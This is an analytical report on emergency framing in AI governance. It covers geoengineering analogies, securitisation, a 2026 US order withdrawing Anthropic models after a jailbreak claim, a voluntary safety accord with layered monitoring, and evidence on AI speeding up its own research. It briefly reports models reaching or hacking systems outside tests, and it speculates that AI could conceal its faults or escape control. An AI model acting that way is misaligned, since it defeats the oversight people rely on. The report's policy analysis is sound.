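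Climate scientists can list about ten systems that might tip, but people who study AI have no comparable list of thresholds to watch for. A threshold can be useful even if people choose it for convenience. Corbett describes how the economist William Nordhaus used 2°C of warming as a reasonable limit in a 1977 model, because the climate had not changed by more than that in 100,000 years. Governments put the figure in the Paris Agreement in 2015. It gave negotiators something definite to discuss, although it doesn't mark the exact point where disaster begins. Governments could similarly choose a limit for AI, such as how much research a system may do without human approval.

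In one sense, a warning about AI has already come in time, since the attack on Hugging Face helped persuade Amodei to call for pacing. But a capable AI, unlike an ice sheet, might conceal its faults, as Kokotajlo fears. The ratio from Lenton and colleagues also applies to laws. If Congress needs 24 months to pass a law and the danger is 12 months away, τ/T is 2. If legislators had drafted and debated the law in advance and needed only six months, the ratio would fall to 0.5. If developers slowed down so that the danger was 24 months away, it would fall to 1 even without preparation. *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees signed, asks for help with preparation, and Amodei's plan would provide some of the slowdown.

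Both accelerating AI development and halting it may work more slowly as emergency remedies than their supporters claim. A company can train a better model in months, but the model's military or medical value depends on building factories, repairing software and running clinical trials, all of which take longer. A government could halt a few companies' training runs in a day, but the chips, the existing models and the knowledge of how to build them would remain, much as heat remained in the simulated ocean. Safety research and treaties would still take years, so a halt is most useful if it comes early enough to leave time for them.

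*Could people undo it?* Particles fall out of the stratosphere within a few years, so a country could stop cooling the planet, though that might cause a termination shock. A developer can't recall a model that others have downloaded, and nobody may be able to switch off a superintelligence. A pause in AI development is much easier to end, but ending it could also cause a shock. Kokotajlo expects a faster race if his ten-year agreement collapses. Limits on the number of chips would make it safer to end a pause, just as emission cuts would make it safer to stop cooling the planet.

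In AI, the person who declares the emergency is often the head of a company that holds most of the evidence. Under Anthropic's 14-day wait, the company decides that there is a danger, chooses the response and carries it out. These are three of Corbett's four tasks, and they would stay with Anthropic even if independent evaluators took over the fourth, monitoring. The five state legislators who called for a pacing framework would also leave the companies to negotiate it. A legislature has more right than any company to recognise an emergency, though it would first need access to the companies' evidence.

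Young expects the states that use solar geoengineering to be powerful rather than especially vulnerable, and the AI race likewise favours countries and companies that are already strong. Geoengineering has also attracted start-ups and investors, but they have far less money and influence than the AI industry. Companies that cite an emergency to call for speed usually sell the product they want to build. Leading companies might also profit from pacing. Campaigners for a ban have less money at stake, but they too have spent years promoting one solution, and the *Breakthrough Journal* essay's warning about geoengineering's advocates could apply to them.

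### Horton's test applied to AI

The table applies Horton's test to three of the arguments about AI. He did not write the test for AI either, and the judgments in the table are not his.

| Claim | High risk? | Urgency? | Necessity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build AI fast to beat rivals | A rival could take the lead, but nobody has shown that this would bring lasting dominance | Measured leads last a few months | Weak, because there are other ways to protect a country |
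| A careful company must build safe AI first | Yes, if careless developers could cause a catastrophe | Yes, if rivals are about to build dangerous systems | Weak, because winning does not stop the others |
| Slow or stop AI | Yes, because even a small chance of extinction is a grave risk | Only if AI is close to escaping control | Depends on the proposal |

The first claim is weak because a country has alternatives to building AI as fast as possible. The United States can restrict chip exports, repair its software, protect its nuclear forces and negotiate with China. The narrower claim, that defenders need time to repair software before attackers get equally good tools, is stronger. But a company can give defenders early access without releasing the model to everyone, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The need to repair software also doesn't justify skipping safety checks on the next model.

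A careful company doesn't prevent any loss just by finishing first. To meet the necessity condition, it would have to explain what it would do with its lead and why nobody else could do the same. Anthropic's preferred argument, the "race to the top", doesn't require the company to show that there is an emergency, because setting a good example is worthwhile in ordinary times too. But for the same reason, the company can't use that argument to excuse unusual risks.

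The case for slowing down comes closest to meeting the conditions. When everyone's life is at stake, even a risk of a few per cent meets the first. Whether the case meets the second depends on how soon AI could automate its own improvement.

Whether slowing AI development is necessary depends on the proposal. If a single company pauses, that may only change which company leads, so its pause is not clearly essential to anyone's survival. A joint slowdown is more plausibly essential, because it would give every developer more time for safety work. But that depends partly on whether restricting the release of dangerous models would be enough, and Amadori denies that it would.

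Preparing to slow down doesn't have to pass the test, because governments can prepare without suspending any ordinary procedure. Like Horton's peak shaving, the July statement doesn't require proof that an emergency has begun.

Young's argument suggests that once governments have the means to halt AI, they may find reasons to use it even when a halt is unnecessary, just as they might use aircraft that are ready to cool the planet. But an unnecessary halt would be easier to correct than an unnecessary attempt to build superintelligence, so the same worry is a stronger objection to developers who want the most powerful system ready in case a rival gets there first.

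### Where the comparison breaks down

Governments can use sulphur particles to counter the effects of carbon dioxide, which is a different substance. In AI, the proposed protection against a dangerous system is often another powerful system, and a company that builds AI to defend people from carelessly built AI could lose control of its own. Markusson warned that geoengineering might itself become the emergency. People who recommend building AI as a remedy often say that AI is also the source of the danger.

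AI developers also don't need an emergency to begin, because private companies are already building frontier AI and will continue even if every emergency argument fails. A country that wanted to cool the planet would have to do something new and conspicuous and justify it to the rest of the world. If it convinced no one, most governments would expect it not to go ahead. Critics of solar geoengineering could therefore keep things as they were by defeating a bad argument for it, but anyone who defeats the argument for racing to build AI still has to persuade companies or governments to slow down, and may need to appeal to urgency to do it.

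For the same reason, the burden of proof doesn't transfer neatly to AI. Horton demanded good answers before anyone took a planetary risk. In AI, that demand would fall on the people who want to build superintelligence, since they are proposing something new and possibly irreversible. But a worldwide ban would require drastic new powers, so its supporters also bear a burden of proof. People who call only their opponents' proposal an extraordinary measure have decided in advance who must justify their position.

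Frontier AI is also developing faster than geoengineering. Two decades after Crutzen's article, no country has tried to cool the planet, and researchers have had time to criticise the idea, run simulations and change their minds. The emergency argument for geoengineering could take years to fail without doing much harm. Nine years passed between Horton's paper and the ocean simulations, and a debate about frontier AI that long would outlast many generations of AI models. Climate scientists can also study volcanoes and use climate models that reproduce much of the past climate, whereas nobody has observed a superintelligence. Some of Horton's questions may therefore have no good answers for AI before the decision is due.

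This makes it unreasonable to demand as much proof before taking any precaution with AI as critics demanded for geoengineering. But it does not make a drastic step safe or suggest that the fastest available remedy is the best one. The simulated oceans did better with gradual action that began early than with a large dose after sixty years of delay. The simulations can't show how AI would behave, but the reasoning applies wherever harm builds up faster than people can repair it. A modest slowdown that starts before anyone is sure of the danger could achieve more than a total halt after a disaster, and would be easier to adjust if the danger turned out to be small.

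An emergency measure also needs an end. Corbett notes that ancient Rome could appoint dictators for limited terms because wars and revolts usually died down by winter. Neither a cooling programme nor an AI race has a natural end point like that. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence names conditions for lifting its proposed ban. People who want to race have been less clear about when the race would end and the normal rules would return.

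## What does urgency do to public decisions about AI?

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, a 1998 book on international relations by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, defines securitisation as presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that officials can handle it outside normal politics. Before officials can do this, someone usually has to convince other people that survival is at stake.

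### How securitisation works

Crisis framing begins when a speaker, often a political leader, says that something people value faces destruction. This may be a country, an economy, a culture or a species. The speaker says it will soon be too late and asks for measures that people would normally resist, such as a ban or spending without a vote.

An audience then has to accept the claim. This might be voters or legislators in a democracy, or a few generals in a dictatorship. Unless they agree, the speaker has only tried to securitise the issue. Their agreement gives him room to break the usual rules, even if he never does.

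Buzan and his co-authors set aside whether the threat is real, since people can securitise an imaginary danger and ignore a real one. Calling a warning about AI "securitisation" therefore doesn't refute it. But Buzan and his co-authors generally preferred normal politics, because a declared emergency cuts debate short and gives power to whoever speaks for security.

In late May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said "We must take those warnings seriously" and proposed steps towards governing AI globally, as Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable*. An important audience had accepted the claim, but no emergency measures followed. Instead, the UN took the ordinary political step of setting up an advisory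 committee that October.

Fisher and Severini object that Guterres treated the statement as the agreed view of experts, though experts disagreed even about whether AI would transform society. They think leaders defer too readily to AI specialists on questions about history and technological change that technical knowledge can't settle. They also fear that governments and companies who believe human-level AI is inevitable will race to build it first, and so help make it inevitable. AI's progress since they wrote in January 2025 has weakened the sceptics' case, but Fisher and Severini's complaint about deference doesn't depend on that case. Their essay interprets the debate and has no data on how governments received the statement.

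American politicians have had more success in securitising China's progress in AI, which they have often used to argue for fewer rules.

### Does emergency language persuade people?

In 2021 the communication researchers Lauren Feldman and P. Sol Hart published an experiment in which American adults read Twitter posts about news stories that used "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency". The choice of term did not affect readers' engagement with the issue, such as their support for climate policy, but "climate emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible. The subject of the stories mattered more. Stories about the damage from climate change left people more afraid and less hopeful than stories about action against it.

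A larger 2024 study by Danielle Goldwert and colleagues found much the same. It tested ten terms on 6,132 people in 63 countries, and none made people more willing to act. These experiments changed only a word or two, so they can't show what years of emergency talk might do.

James Patterson and colleagues (2021) reviewed research on the political effects of emergency frames in environmental policy and found no single effect. They sorted the possible effects into five dimensions, because a frame that motivates one group may exhaust or alienate another. An official declaration of emergency can commit a city council to act or become an easy substitute for acting. Their review was a guide to what campaigners should consider and did not measure the size of any effect.

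Most experiments on AI messages have measured public opinion. In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults about an AI arms race with China. Some read that America should invest heavily to stay ahead, some read a warning that the race could lead to catastrophic war, and others read an appeal to common humanity. The warning about war had the clearest effect, and its readers favoured cooperating with China over investing more in military AI. But respondents overall weakly agreed with both policies, and their support for one was almost unrelated to their support for the other. A message about a race may therefore raise support for spending without lowering support for cooperation.

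Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines about AI also measured people's opinions straight after they read them. None of these experiments tested ministers, legislators or regulators under a deadline. To learn what urgency does to officials, researchers would need to give them the same evidence with and without a claim that time was short, and see whether they asked fewer questions or accepted weaker proof when told it was. Two decisions in 2026 offer some evidence, but nobody can observe what the same people would have done with more time.

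### The June 2026 withdrawal

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in America and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

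Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that a "frenzied process" inside the administration preceded the letter. A researcher at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that might let criminals use Fable for cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive told officials about it. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and acted only after the company refused.

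Anthropic gave a very different account that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company complained that the letter gave no details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It believed the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic had reviewed, Fable found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic said that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, almost no company could release a new one.

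An independent laboratory could have tested much of this by giving the same code to Fable and to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Anthropic named as equally capable. If Anthropic was right, the order protected nobody, because attackers could still use GPT-5.5. But even a short wait for the test might have been harmful if Sacks was right. The government could also fairly say that a temporary withdrawal is easy to reverse, whereas nobody can undo a successful cyberattack. Restoring access doesn't compensate the customers who lost a tool they relied on, though. *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown (Axios, 2026)* also warned that people abroad might decide not to build their future on American AI.

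### Was the order legal?

Congress had already given the Commerce Department a faster way to impose export controls than the normal rulemaking process, in which an agency publishes a draft and answers the public's objections. The department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the power as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented, because it covered foreigners everywhere.

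The law was a poor fit. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a regulation about military intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China. The letter also cited a law on temporary controls for new technology that is essential to national security. Neither clearly makes using an AI model an export. A customer sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. The department's earlier guidance had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that rivals can train their own models on the answers, though that takes many questions.

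Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible for controlling the weights and perhaps dangerous answers, but much less clear for banning all foreign access. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it.

The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, eight days before the models became available again, so a judge had little time to rule. The government had acted without public comment, published reasons or an independent check of the disputed facts. In securitisation terms, officials hardly needed to persuade an audience, because Congress had given them the power years earlier and the letter was secret until Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

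Because of the secrecy, outsiders also could not tell whether officials had a sound security reason for the June order or were taking revenge. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right.

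Days earlier, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. On 12 June, Anthropic repeated that it wanted the government to have this power under a law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The government had used the power before Congress passed any such law.

### From one letter to regular approval

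On 26 June the Commerce Department let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls four days later, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that, in return for a calmer relationship, the company promised to show future models to federal authorities before release. It also proposed working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Such a scale might have shortened the June dispute, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* said had shown that the industry needed a consistent method.

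The emergency order ended, but government approval of new models continued. On the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said he had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a wider release in early July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI received no order like Anthropic's, but it had just seen that a company that refused could receive one.

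President Trump's executive order of 2 June on sharing new models with the government stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Officials reportedly completed the voluntary framework under the order in early August but kept it secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unpublished on 13 October. Conner also wrote the critique for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, so the two articles are not independent. But *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, reached a similar verdict on the June letter, calling it the mandatory preclearance that the executive order had ruled out, with even less process.

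As a result of the episode, federal officials now examine some powerful models before the public can use them, which many people who fear AI have long wanted. But the public can't see which models they examine, what standard they apply or whether they treat rival companies alike. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to require disclosure whenever a president uses that power, let companies challenge the decision in court, and perhaps give itself the power to overrule it.

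### The White House accord

In September, by contrast, the government faced louder warnings and ordered nothing. On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay on pacing, Trump and the heads of several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chip company Nvidia, and Amodei for Anthropic. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for that company. The accord has one page of text and one page of signatures.

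Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train or release frontier models:

1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too.
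4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

Large banks use similar layers of review, so that no one is the only person checking their own work. The controls must cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other computer systems. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside a test.

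The accord has no legal authority and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. It mentions that laws may eventually make sense, but the companies promised to follow the accord regardless. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. On the same day, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal safety team can't do much if executives ignore it, so the board committee could matter a good deal if its members are truly independent.

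Amodei and the five state legislators had asked for a limit on how fast a company may improve its models, but none of the four layers sets one. Trump, the most important audience for their warnings, had rejected the idea of an emergency and agreed to measures that required no concessions from him. The accord nominally added scrutiny of the companies but let them choose their auditors. OpenAI's embedded assessments, which began in November, show that the accord had some effect. Safety researchers could complain that the programme fell short, but the promise was voluntary, so they could not enforce anything better.

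Urgency affected the two decisions differently. In June a small group of officials believed there was an immediate danger and had a law they could use, so they acted quickly and explained little. In September many people believed there was a larger danger, but the president preferred speed and no existing law let them overrule him.

### Do emergency powers outlast emergencies?

American history gives good reason to worry that emergency measures will outlast the emergency. About six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, with 16 of its new surveillance powers set to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. The law behind export controls expired in August 2001, and presidents kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year until Congress passed the present law in 2018. The Commerce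 Department relied on that law in June.

Some of these cases are more worrying than others. The emergency declaration on export controls mostly kept ordinary rules in force after Congress failed to renew them. Legislators did review the Patriot Act's powers, but by then the agencies depended on them and few legislators wanted to be blamed for the next attack. Officials who approve AI models may also learn to avoid blame, because an official who approves a dangerous model will face an inquiry, while hardly anyone will notice if he delays a harmless one.

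During the 2008 financial crisis, Congress acted quickly under a real deadline and still improved the proposal it was given. On 20 September, the US Treasury sent Congress a three-page plan to spend $700 billion on troubled mortgage assets, with no review by the courts. Congress passed a law 13 days after receiving the plan, even though the House rejected an earlier version. The law added a special inspector general, an oversight panel and some court review, released the money in stages, and set a date when the power would end. Someone who says there is no time for a legislature should therefore explain why two weeks would be too long.

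In 2008, everyone could see the banks failing, but Congress may not have such visible evidence of a crisis with AI. Congress also acted only after the financial crisis had begun, and waiting that long would be too late if an AI had already escaped control.

### Kornbluh's faster law

Karen Kornbluh, a former American ambassador to the OECD, wants Congress to write rules that keep working when the government is slow. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026), she proposes that a company prove a powerful model meets safety standards before releasing it, as drug companies do with new medicines. Independent testers would check the evidence. At present, American officials who want to stop a model have to find a law that applies and a reason to stop it. Under her plan, the model would stay unreleased until the company had met the standards, so hiding information from a slow regulator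 would delay the company's own release.

Technical and security experts would set the standards by a deadline. Under a framework by Senator Mark Kelly that she praises, agencies would have six months to define hazard levels for AI, similar to laboratory biosafety levels, and the safeguards for each. If an agency missed a deadline, a default rule would take effect automatically. Congress did this with hazardous waste in 1984, when it told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for several groups of waste and banned dumping any group on land if the agency was late. Industry then had a reason to want the standards finished, and the agency completed the last large group in May 1990, the month they were due.

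Kornbluh also wants citizens and state attorneys general to be able to sue companies that break the rules. She prefers duties written into law over a regulator with wide discretion, because the Supreme Court has let the president fire the heads of most independent agencies and told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law. If a president appointed a regulator who did nothing, the duties would still bind the companies, and citizens and states could enforce them.

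Congress would first have to pass all this, probably over the objections of a president who said in China that he opposed "anything to control" the technology. Money is another obstacle, since the government's AI testing centre has a budget of about $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs. The default rule would also be harder to write than a ban on dumping waste. Blocking every new model by default could stop many harmless ones, and Congress might repeal the rule under pressure, but letting them through by default would reward companies for delay.

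A deeper problem may be that safety is hard to prove. Anthropic said in February that its tests often could not show whether a model's risk was high or low. A law that demanded proof of safety would keep such a model off the market, which supporters of a ban would welcome and accelerationists would oppose. Checking models only before release would also miss those that a company uses privately to build their successors. A House bill that Kornbluh describes would require checks before broad internal use as well.

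She ends with her own closing-window claim: "The window to control AI is closing." Some of her evidence concerns harm that is urgent but that Congress could still reduce with a law next year. For instance, government investigators got four chatbots to help them plot a bombing and a power-grid attack in less than 12 hours per plan. Her claim about the window depends on her other evidence, about AI speeding up its own development and perhaps escaping control. However, she uses the claim to ask legislators to decide sooner, and leaves the decision with them. If she is wrong about the window, the country gets a flawed law early and can amend it.

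### A citizens' assembly

Landemore and Tang want to involve more people in the decision through a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of governments and AI companies. Organizers of such assemblies usually choose members by lottery, adjusted so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and education. The members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the evidence in small groups and vote on recommendations. Companies have less to offer them because they don't have to win an election or raise money.

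Outside evaluators would collect facts on whether developers were slowing down. The assembly would be the witness in Landemore and Tang's stag hunt, and all sides could trust it because none of them had chosen its members. Patel and Wilson (2025) made a related proposal in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, a few weeks after the Paris AI summit. They noted that organisers were already setting up a global assembly, though its first subject would be the climate.

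Independence would be hard to achieve across borders. If a lottery for assembly seats gave everyone on Earth an equal chance, about 17% of the members would come from China and 4% from the United States. American officials might refuse to trust the result, and Chinese members might not feel free to contradict their government. The assembly would also rely on evaluators for its facts, since its members couldn't inspect a data centre. If companies limited what the evaluators saw, even an honest assembly could wrongly reassure people.

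Governments can also reject or weaken an assembly's proposals. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter", but he then rejected some and his government weakened others. The convention's 150 citizens, who had met from October 2019 to June 2020, gave the government's response a poor mark. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens had more effect. It spent five weekends on abortion, starting in November 2016, and its advice led to a referendum in May 2018 that changed the constitution. That process took 18 months, three times the six months in Amodei's September warning.

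Software could make consultation faster and larger. Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites the British government's consultation for its 2023 AI summit, in which AI tools sorted responses from more than 100,000 people into themes. But sorting responses doesn't give people a chance to hear each other and change their minds, which is the main reason to hold an assembly. People who distrust AI companies might also object to AI summarising their views on it.

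*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes that a citizens assembly meet before an emergency to limit what officials may do when they have to move quickly, and that assemblies review afterwards whether officials acted legitimately. An assembly that met in 2025 could have decided how much evidence the government must publish when it withdraws a model. In July 2026 it could have questioned the Commerce Department about the letter of 12 June.

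## How good is the evidence that little time is left?

Kornbluh's closing window and Amodei's six-month warning both depend on judgments about timing. People who say that little time is left may mean the date when AI becomes able to do something (the capability date), when that ability becomes dangerous (the danger date), or when it becomes too late to prevent the harm (the deadline). Most of the available evidence is about the capability date.

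### Three dates

Computer security shows how far apart the arrival of a capability, the danger from it and the deadline for acting can be. Claude Mythos Preview could find serious software flaws in April 2026, when only chosen organisations had it. The danger to everyone else would come when attackers had something similar, which would be October or November if the lag of six to seven months that Epoch AI measured for open-weight models on cyber tasks held. A hospital that needed four months to repair its systems would have had to start by June or July.

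The deadline therefore comes before the danger, and Lenton and colleagues call the time between them the reaction time. If the reaction time changes, the deadline moves even if AI stays the same. For example, if the hospital learned to repair its systems in a week, it could wait until the autumn.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's August report that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. These judgments are compatible because METR assessed capability separately from danger, and an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger.

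### Forecasts that were too slow

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

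| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an important open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | Hundreds solved by October 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by METR's measure | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
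| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |

The mathematics forecast, the median answer of more than 1,000 researchers in a December 2024 survey, was the furthest off. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Former Google chief Eric Schmidt was one of the few who expected it, and AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

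Todd explains two mistakes in his forecasts. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread test scores. On a typical test, going from 2% to 4% is about as big an advance as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that has been gaining a few points a year may suddenly gain dozens.

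Most of these questions are about test scores or sales. Forecasters did well when they predicted AI's wider effects. Most expected no large change in economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. The record gives good reason to expect new capabilities sooner than most people predict, but it doesn't show that their consequences will also come early.

### Forecasts that were too fast

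Company leaders erred slightly in the other direction, predicting events too early. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, listeners should have expected it in six to 18 months. If the same rule held for Amodei's September 2026 warning about swarms of agents, the swarms could take over the internet between March 2027 and March 2028. But the rule comes mostly from predictions about what AI would be able to do, and Amodei was predicting a disaster.

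AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks well-known public predictions and had settled five of them by September. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. Elon Musk was wrong that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Sam Altman had expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025, and Amodei had expected AI to be writing 90% of code.

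The site's 20% success rate is based on only five predictions, chosen from the most attention-grabbing ones, so it is weak evidence about forecasters in general. It is more relevant to closing-window claims, which tend to come from similarly prominent people. Some of the failed predictions were also fairly close to correct. For example, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's new code by June 2026, though most programmers work elsewhere.

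The oldest failed prediction on the list went wrong for a different reason. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists kept their jobs, partly because they also talk to doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

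### What happened to "AI 2027"

Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. In it, AI outdoes the best human programmers by March 2027, takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Todd points out that 2027 was closer to the authors' single most likely date for such AI than to their median, the date by which they thought it had an even chance of arriving. A median is usually later, because AI can't arrive before today but could be delayed for decades. Kokotajlo's own median was 2028 when the scenario came out. Critics still often treat 2027 as the authors' firm prediction.

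The authors then moved their dates back. By November 2025, Kokotajlo's estimate was around 2030. The next month his group released a new forecasting model. It put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old model had, mainly because it assumed less help from AI in the years before that. The group's 2026 plan for a ten-year delay likewise has superintelligence due in 2030.

Todd reports an estimate from the group that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes the scenario one of the more accurate forecasts he examined. It even underestimated revenue, predicting an annualized $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

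The scenario takes 32 months to reach superintelligence. At 70% to 90% of that speed, it would take 36 to 46 months and get there between spring 2028 and early 2029. This estimate assumes that the rest of the scenario would run only slightly late, as the first part has, even though the first part described AI improving steadily with people in charge of the research and the rest depends on AI taking over that research.

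### Is AI speeding up its own development?

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to answer this question. They studied internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of AI research inside a leading company. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

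METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

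The result depends on how METR did the calculation. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's early scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. An index like this also has no natural unit, so "twice as fast" partly reflects how its designers spaced the scale.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

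Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the material could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, but outsiders have to trust some of METR's judgments without seeing the evidence. METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started using large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach them to reason. Anthropic's models showed a very similar change only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit a year later. If so, the industry has sped up once, and coding agents need not be the cause.

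Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the first half of this account. Progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time reasoning models appeared, but not on the fourth, which used unusual programming problems and allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. Nostalgebraist's explanation still has to be weighed against what METR saw inside the company and couldn't publish. Repeating the study would help, because a one-off gain from a new training method should level off, whereas AI's help should keep growing as the models improve.

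### Faster progress or runaway progress?

Even if METR is right about the cause, a doubling of speed doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating. Suppose that people's work improves AI by one unit. The better AI helps them gain another half unit, which leads to another quarter, and so on. The total approaches two units, so research goes twice as fast as it would without AI's help and then stays at that speed. Progress would keep accelerating only if each unit led to at least one more.

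Tom Davidson, who studies such feedback loops, makes a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He thinks the findings strongly support an earlier date for fully automated AI research, but only moderately support an intelligence explosion, in which progress then accelerates all the way to superintelligence. The doubling rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would stop AI from speeding up research at all. It leaves open whether the shortage will matter later, when huge numbers of AI researchers are waiting for chips to run their experiments.

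Mowshowitz (2026) is more alarmed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He calculates that the speed-up is several months ahead of *AI 2027* and that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also notes that many specialists were surprised; Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's result also counts against the assumption that led Kokotajlo's group to push its dates back in December 2025. But a simple extrapolation assumes that the loop will keep getting stronger, which Davidson considers unsettled.

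### The pretraining record

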